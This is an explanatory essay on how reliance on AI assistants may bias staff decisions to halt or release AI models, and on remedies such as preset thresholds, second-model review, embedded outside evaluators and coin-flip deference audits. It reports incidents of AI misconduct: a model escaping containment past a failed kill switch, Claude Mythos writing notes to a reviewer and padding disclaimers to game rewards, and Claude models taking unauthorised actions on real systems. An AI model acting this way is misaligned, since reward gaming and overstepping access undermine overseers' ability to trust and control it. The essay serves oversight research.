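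So OpenAI had become much more willing to stop, even though its staff presumably used AI no less in September than in June. That counts against the idea that heavy use alone prevents people from halting a model. Recent experience of harm, new rules and public attention can all outweigh the effect of heavy use. But willingness to stop isn't enough if the controls don't work. The company's kill switch failed during the September incident, according to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

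### Anthropic's rollbacks and dismissed warnings

Anthropic made some of its stop decisions before any public incident. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 it threw away three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview. Staff had noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that didn't mention a reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to score well on honesty. Both were signs that it was learning to win rewards without doing its tasks properly. Staff changed the training tasks and went back to a snapshot from before the model had learned these habits.

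The people who caught this had to know what ordinary output looked like. A note to a reviewer is harmless in itself, and a summary of the model's test scores might not have mentioned it. Anthropic doesn't specify whether staff found the notes or a monitor flagged them. Because they noticed early, stopping also meant losing little work. A month later, they might have had to choose between discarding a month's work and trying to train the habits away.

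By spring, Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than it could check them. In April it began a freeze of about a month on all changes to the tasks in use while it rebuilt the system. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems and reinstated them only once they were fixed.

Anthropic also found a failure that is the opposite of automation bias. Its automated monitors had correctly flagged some flawed tasks, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false positives, so the tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. The reviewers judged independently of the monitors and were wrong. Anthropic is now making it harder to dismiss a flag, which should help if most flags are right but also gives the monitors more influence over what staff do.

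After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during outside cybersecurity tests, Anthropic paused such tests for its unreleased models. It also briefly paused its own cybersecurity tests and stopped using the riskier training tasks for several weeks. Some of those tasks were still on hold when the company disclosed the pause on 31 August, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) also reports.

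Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the general public, saying it was too dangerous. In April 2026 it offered a preview only to members of a programme called Project Glasswing, including Apple, Amazon and Cisco, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). By 28 May it planned to release models of similar ability to all customers within weeks, citing "swift progress" on safeguards, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reports. It released a safer version in June. Anthropic therefore held back a valuable product for about two months, while Claude was writing most of the company's code.

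None of these accounts describes Claude advising anyone on whether to release Mythos or stop its training. That is weak evidence that Claude gave no such advice, because a company explaining a decision would rarely list the questions its staff had asked an assistant. Most of the analysts in the farming trial didn't mention their agent either.

In these records, staff ignored warnings from AI more often than they were falsely reassured by it. But the records probably undercount false reassurance. When staff ignore an alarm, it stays in a log where investigators can find it. If an assistant tells an engineer that an odd result is harmless, there may be no alarm, and investigators would have to search the engineer's conversations to find out what happened, which they have no reason to do unless something visibly goes wrong.

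### Wanting to slow down and being able to

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). By the next day it had more than 1,200 signatures (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

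Many of these people work at companies where staff use AI all day, so the petition is evidence that heavy users can still favour slowing down. It doesn't show that their judgment is unaffected, because nobody has published how much the signatories use AI or compared them with colleagues who didn't sign. Supporting a way to slow the whole industry is also much easier than halting a particular model the week before its launch.

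Signing also didn't require much defiance. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition within hours, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *1,200 AI workers call for a slowdown* (2026). The petition therefore can't show whether staff would oppose an employer that wanted to continue.

Competition is a separate obstacle to stopping. Many signatories wanted the ability to slow down but asked a government for help because "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone", as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) put it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose two companies each value a joint pause at 3 points and a race at 1. If only one pauses, it gets 0 and its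 rival gets 4. Each company does better by continuing, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival pauses and 1 instead of 0 if its rival continues. Both therefore continue and get 1 each, when they could have had 3.

An executive in this position might read the raw logs, correctly conclude that a pause would be safer for everyone, and still let the run continue. The slant of the assistant's advice doesn't affect this decision, so failing to stop isn't by itself evidence that reliance on AI has eroded anyone's judgment. Competition could also hide such erosion, because an executive with sound judgment and one who just follows the assistant's memo would both continue.

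In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training without a formal agreement to do so, which shows that the dilemma isn't absolute. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, observes that the two companies seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that customers left. Both were reportedly preparing to go public. After a widely reported incident, a short pause can reassure customers and investors, so commercial pressure may favour it. A long pause, or one prompted by a worry that outsiders don't know about, has no such commercial benefit.

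Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan the pauses were a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the industry instead of ad hoc decisions, and said the companies still seemed to lack serious preventative controls.

A company's pace can diverge from the judgment of its senior staff. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI released Astra at around the same time, in early September. His warning was about the pace of future development, and he didn't say that Astra was unsafe to release. He favoured a slower pace but looked to the rest of the industry to make it possible. An engineer or safety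 lead with the same view may find it even harder to act on it alone.

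## What would keep the decision independent, and at what cost?

The simplest remedy is to ban the use of AI in stop decisions. The safety lead would read the logs, check the statistics and write the memo without an assistant, so no assistant could bias the work.

Banning AI from the analysis would make the work slower and less accurate. In the farming trial, 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and the median analysis took 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it, according to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). A flawed analysis can also lead a company to continue when it should stop, so the loss of accuracy might outweigh the gain in independence. There is also often too much evidence to read in full. If a run produces 100,000 transcripts and each takes three minutes to read, one person would need 5,000 hours, or nearly three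 working years. Staff could read only a small sample and would miss most rare failures.

A ban would also be incomplete, because the lead would still receive test results that models helped to produce. A company could instead ban only AI recommendations on the final choice, but in the farming trial most of the agent's influence came through smaller choices, which such a ban would not cover. A company also can't simply pick staff who resist the agent's influence, because experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI made no reliable difference to it, although a trial of 50 people could easily have missed a moderate one.

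The other remedies keep the AI and change how people use it.

### Deciding before reading the AI's answer

A lead who writes down a view before opening the memo can then compare the two. Psychologists call this kind of deliberate obstacle cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three versions in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment in which 199 people chose meal ingredients. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These obstacles reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations from the AI did. But participants rated the most effective designs worst, and people who enjoy hard thinking benefited most.

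The need for such obstacles may grow as assistants improve. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 recruiters each judged 44 job applications, knowing roughly how accurate their AI was. Recruiters whose AI was right about 75% of the time did better than those whose AI was right about 85%, because they spent longer on each application and checked more. One suggestion in the article is to make people engage with a case before they see the AI's recommendation. Dell'Acqua doesn't recommend buying less accurate AI.

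Writing down a view doesn't guarantee that anyone will keep it. The physicians in the dermatology study always answered first, and still gave up about a third of the correct answers that the AI disputed. The record is still useful because a company can count how often its leads change their minds after reading the memo, and in which direction. If they nearly always move towards the assistant's view, the record shows a pattern that the leads probably couldn't have reported themselves.

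To have a view worth recording, the lead needs some evidence that the assistant didn't select. An hour with the raw scores and a random sample of transcripts might be enough for a release decision that takes weeks. An on-call engineer with 30 minutes could record only a sentence or two.

### Hearing the best case for each side

A lead can also ask the assistant for the strongest argument for halting and the strongest for continuing. Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest something similar after their trial with the farming data, where the agent usually argued for one option.

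*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 192 people recruited online. Participants answered difficult two-option questions with help from GPT-4, which was right on 75% of them. They knew it was usually but not always right. Half read its arguments for both answers before talking to it freely. This made them more accurate on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, but not overall.

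Those two results are compatible. If a model is right three times out of four, a gain of 9 percentage points on the questions it gets wrong would be cancelled by a loss of only 3 points on the questions it gets right. For a stop decision, that trade could still be worthwhile, because missing a dangerous model may do far more harm than a needless delay. But it would also cause more needless delays, and participants who can't judge the subject are a poor guide to how specialists who can would perform.

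Two well-written arguments can also make lopsided evidence look balanced. If 40 tests suggest that a model is safe and one badly designed test suggests otherwise, a lead who reads a page on each side may come away too worried. The assistant also still chooses which facts go into each argument. Sending the lead to look for more evidence may not fix this. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, participants became more confident in the AI's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

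### Rules written before the results

A company can reduce the room for persuasion by deciding in advance what result will make it stop. Publishing that threshold makes it harder to talk a lead into a new one. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These often contain "if-then" commitments, in which a specified finding triggers a specified response.

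The rule has to cover the analysis as well as the threshold. In the earlier example of 100 hacking tasks, the same model scored 38% or 55% depending on how the analyst counted repeated attempts, unreliable tasks and refusals. A company that sets only the 50% threshold in advance leaves those choices to the assistant. Before anyone runs the test, the company could also write down the number of attempts, how to count refusals and the supporting tools. It could then require staff to report the result under that plan, even if they later prefer another.

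Fixed criteria go out of date quickly, which is why Anthropic stopped relying on predefined tests. They also miss dangers that nobody anticipated. OpenAI's rule of pausing when staff can't clear an alarm covers more of these dangers, because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. But it also causes more needless pauses. If most alarms turn out to be false, staff may start clearing them out of habit, as people do with permission requests from coding agents.

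### Advice from another company's model

If the lead's usual assistant has a blind spot, a model from a different developer might not share it. AI models sometimes reach different conclusions from the same data. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (Alizadeh et al., 2026) reports that 15.8% of the statistical models that OpenAI's Codex fitted showed a significant positive effect, compared with 3.8% of those that Claude Code fitted.

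A second model helps less the more its mistakes overlap with those of the first. Suppose each model misses 10% of hazards. If their misses are unrelated, only 1% of hazards get past both. If the second model misses half of what the first one misses, 5% get past both, and nearly half of the expected benefit is lost. Developers train their models on much of the same text with similar methods, and all 102 models in Conlon and Schwardmann's study shared the flaw of favouring the user's inclination. An executive whose question reveals the answer they hope for may therefore get that answer from both models.

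A second model can also make the result worse if its changes are final. LeadDev's *Your AI-coding agents might need an org chart* (2026) describes an experiment in which Codex reviewed code that Claude had written. Codex fixed 3 failures but broke 13 correct solutions, which lowered the success rate from 91.4% to 82.8%, and the cost more than doubled. For a stop decision, having a person open the logs when the models disagree would be safer than letting the second model rewrite the analysis.

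The company should also choose the second model before the decision, because an executive who can consult five models could stop at the first one that favours release. People tend to like advisers who agree with them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, agreement with participants' own views was the most common reason for preferring an AI adviser.

### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators have no launch to protect, and they can look at evidence that the company's staff and assistants did not select. Until recently, they often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. In September 2026, leading AI companies promised to let outside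 evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months. METR plans to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for misbehaviour that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. This work could give OpenAI's leaders a separate assessment of a model before anyone writes the release memo.

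The evaluators still depend on OpenAI in some respects. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. But Apollo may explain publicly how these limits affect its conclusions. That is an improvement on the terms in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's (2026) post on its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but says the access falls short of what Sam Altman had promised.

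Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding outside evaluators "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in actual decisions. The four claims Apollo will assess concern OpenAI's models and whether people could detect the models' misbehaviour, but not how OpenAI's executives use AI when they read the results.

### Reasons, practice and labels

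Holding people accountable can make them check more carefully. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants who expected to answer for their overall performance or accuracy made fewer automation errors. But an assistant can also write an executive's justification, so a board should ask questions the executive can't answer from the memo, such as which logs they opened and what result would have changed the decision. It should ask them about decisions to continue as well as decisions to stop, because continuing becomes the easier choice if only a halt requires an explanation.

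Regular practice without AI is meant to prevent deskilling. A safety lead might spend half a day each month, about 2% of their working time, reviewing a past run by hand and then comparing the findings with the assistant's. Colleagues would plant a flaw in some of the runs. The comparison would also show which flaws the assistant misses. No study has tested whether this amount of practice is enough, and the Polish endoscopists are a discouraging precedent, since their unaided detection rate fell even though they still did many examinations without AI.

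It would take less work to label every part of a dossier that a model wrote, graded or selected, so that the executive knows where to look harder. But in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, people trusted a reply less when it had an AI label, yet it influenced them just as much. And if a model helped with nearly every page, the labels wouldn't show the executive where to look harder.

Labelling the choices would probably help more. For example, the assistant's report could include a note that it counted only first attempts at the hacking tasks, and that counting five attempts would raise the score from 38% to 46%. Pipeline Mag's *Showing Users an Agent's Hidden Decisions Costs Effort* (2026), an AI-generated article, summarises two studies of this idea, one from the University of Washington and one from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto. When people saw the decisions an agent had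 made without being asked, they deferred less and considered more alternatives, but they also needed more time or effort. Neither study involved coding agents or real stakes.

### Measuring deference with a coin flip

A company could test which of these remedies works for its own staff by adapting the design of the farming trial. Staff would receive realistic dossiers about fictional models, with evidence that a competent person could read either way. A coin flip would decide whether the assistant favours halting or continuing, and the assistant would make the best honest case for that side. The company would then compare how often staff halt in each condition. If they halt in 65% of cases when the assistant favours halting and in 35% when it favours continuing, at least 30% of the decisions depended on which side the assistant took.

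The coin flip should come before the assistant summarises the logs, because otherwise the audit would measure only the effect of the assistant's arguments and miss the effect of what its summary left out. It would also help to have staff decide some cases without the assistant. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), clinicians received AI advice on every case except one chosen at random. In an audit, such cases would show whether the assistant shifts decisions towards continuing, towards halting or equally in both directions.

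Asking staff whether the assistant misled them would be much easier but unreliable. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about financial or emotional decisions. Advisers secretly instructed to promote a worse option raised the odds that people would prefer it roughly five- to eightfold. In the financial scenarios, 87% and 79% of participants still called the two kinds of misleading adviser helpful, compared with 98% for the neutral one.

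The number of decisions needed depends on the size of the effect. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the stopping rates under the two leans. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

independent decisions. For rates of 35% and 65%, this is $7.84 \times 0.455 / 0.09$, or about 40.

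Few companies could find 80 people for one decision each, so each person would have to judge several dossiers. A cautious person will tend to stop in all of them, which means that six decisions from one person contain less information than one decision from each of six people. If everyone keeps the same lean throughout, the company must multiply $n$ by $1 + (m-1)r$, where $m$ is the number of dossiers per person and $r$ is the correlation between one person's decisions. With six dossiers and a correlation of 0.2, the requirement doubles:

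| Stopping rates under the two leans | Independent decisions per group | People per group, six dossiers each |
|---|---|---|
| 35% and 65% | 40 | 14 |
| 40% and 60% | 95 | 32 |
| 45% and 55% | 389 | 130 |

Nobody knows the correlation for safety staff. The sepsis researchers planned for a range of 0.1 to 0.4, which would mean 10 to 20 people per group in the first row. The company would need fewer people if it flipped a coin separately for each dossier, because each person's general caution would then affect both groups about equally. But participants might become suspicious if the assistant's advice was more cautious on some dossiers than on others.

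A large company probably has enough on-call engineers and safety researchers to detect a 30-point effect. It could not detect a 10-point effect, so a reassuring result from a small audit would be weak evidence of independence. It also has only one chief executive, who is unlikely to read 80 fictional dossiers. The company can therefore learn from the audit about the people who prepare and review the evidence, but much less about the person who makes the final decision.

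### Testing staff without telling them

An audit works best if people don't know what it measures. Someone who expects the assistant to be biased will check it more carefully than usual, so the company will underestimate how much staff normally defer to it. But covert testing means deceiving employees about a tool they rely on, and a poor result could damage someone's career.

Staff could agree in advance to occasional exercises without being told the dates or the purpose, and receive a full explanation afterwards. Researchers outside the management line could hold the individual results and give the company only the averages. Executives should take part on the same terms, since an audit that only junior staff undergo would look like surveillance. The assistant should make only honest arguments for the side it is assigned to favour, as it did in the farming trial, so that staff are deceived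 about why it favours that side but not about the facts.

The company should never randomly choose which side an assistant favors in a live decision, because an assistant assigned to favor continuing could contribute to the release of a dangerous model. Surprise alarm drills carry a less obvious risk, because an engineer who has been through several may dismiss a real alarm as another drill. Staff should have to treat every alarm as real, including by pausing the run.

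People may halt more readily in a simulation than they would at work, because a fictional halt doesn't delay a launch or annoy colleagues. They may also try less hard. Rewards and feedback made people reject more wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's experiments, so an audit with no stakes could overstate deference. It could also understate it, because real pressure to launch might make advice to continue more welcome. A company could make the exercise more realistic by using disguised dossiers from its own past decisions and imposing the original deadlines, but the most experienced staff might recognise the cases.

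The difference between the two leans is more reliable than either stopping rate alone. If low stakes raise both rates by 10 points, the difference stays about the same. It becomes misleading only if the stakes change how much people listen to the assistant.

### Should people keep the final say?

All these remedies make sense only if a company should want human judgment in the decision. If AI systems become better than people at making it, keeping human judgment independent could lead to more mistakes.

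That question became a public dispute in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. They argue that once an AI is demonstrably better at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to let it decide is irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive much less if statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers.

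Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to hand decisions to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Amodei had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Other executives rejected a handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported for Newsweek that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Altman had told the UN Security Council in September that AI systems could come to make decisions people no longer understand or control. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control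 of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman went further and called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

Amodei replied on the day of the Axios report that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should not give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He opposes letting AI govern society, but said that letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, can save lives. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. Axios stood by its report.

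Observers disagree about Amodei's reply. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he didn't address his earlier remarks. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argues that one can reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the reply consistent with Amodei's public record, but thinks the companies that oppose a handover have no workable plan for avoiding one while they build superintelligence. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that Ball told a Harvard audience that many people in the industry accept such a future because they think it is inevitable, not because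 they think it is good.

The executives disagree less about stop decisions than about society in general. Amodei wrote that people should continue to meaningfully supervise AI when it helps build the next generation of AI, and that companies may need to slow or stop such work without that supervision. But his distinction between governing and completing tasks is hard to maintain inside a company. An executive who delegates parts of the analysis could, like the analysts in the farming trial, keep the final decision and still have little influence over it.

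The comparison with self-driving cars is also weaker for stop decisions. Cars drive millions of miles and their crashes can be counted, but stop decisions are rare and companies seldom learn whether they were right. It would therefore be hard to show that an AI makes these decisions better than people do, especially when it is judging itself or a closely related model.

Even if an AI were shown to be better than people at judging which runs to stop, people might still be worth keeping. Suppose the AI misses 2% of dangerous runs and people miss 20%. If either can stop a run and their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.4% of dangerous runs get past both, so adding people removes four-fifths of the AI's misses. It also causes more needless halts. If the AI wrongly stops 5% of safe runs and people wrongly stop 10%, together they stop 14.5%. OpenAI already lets its monitors pause some tasks without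 waiting for a person, and a company could extend that power while leaving every decision to continue with people. But the benefit disappears if people approve whatever the AI approves.
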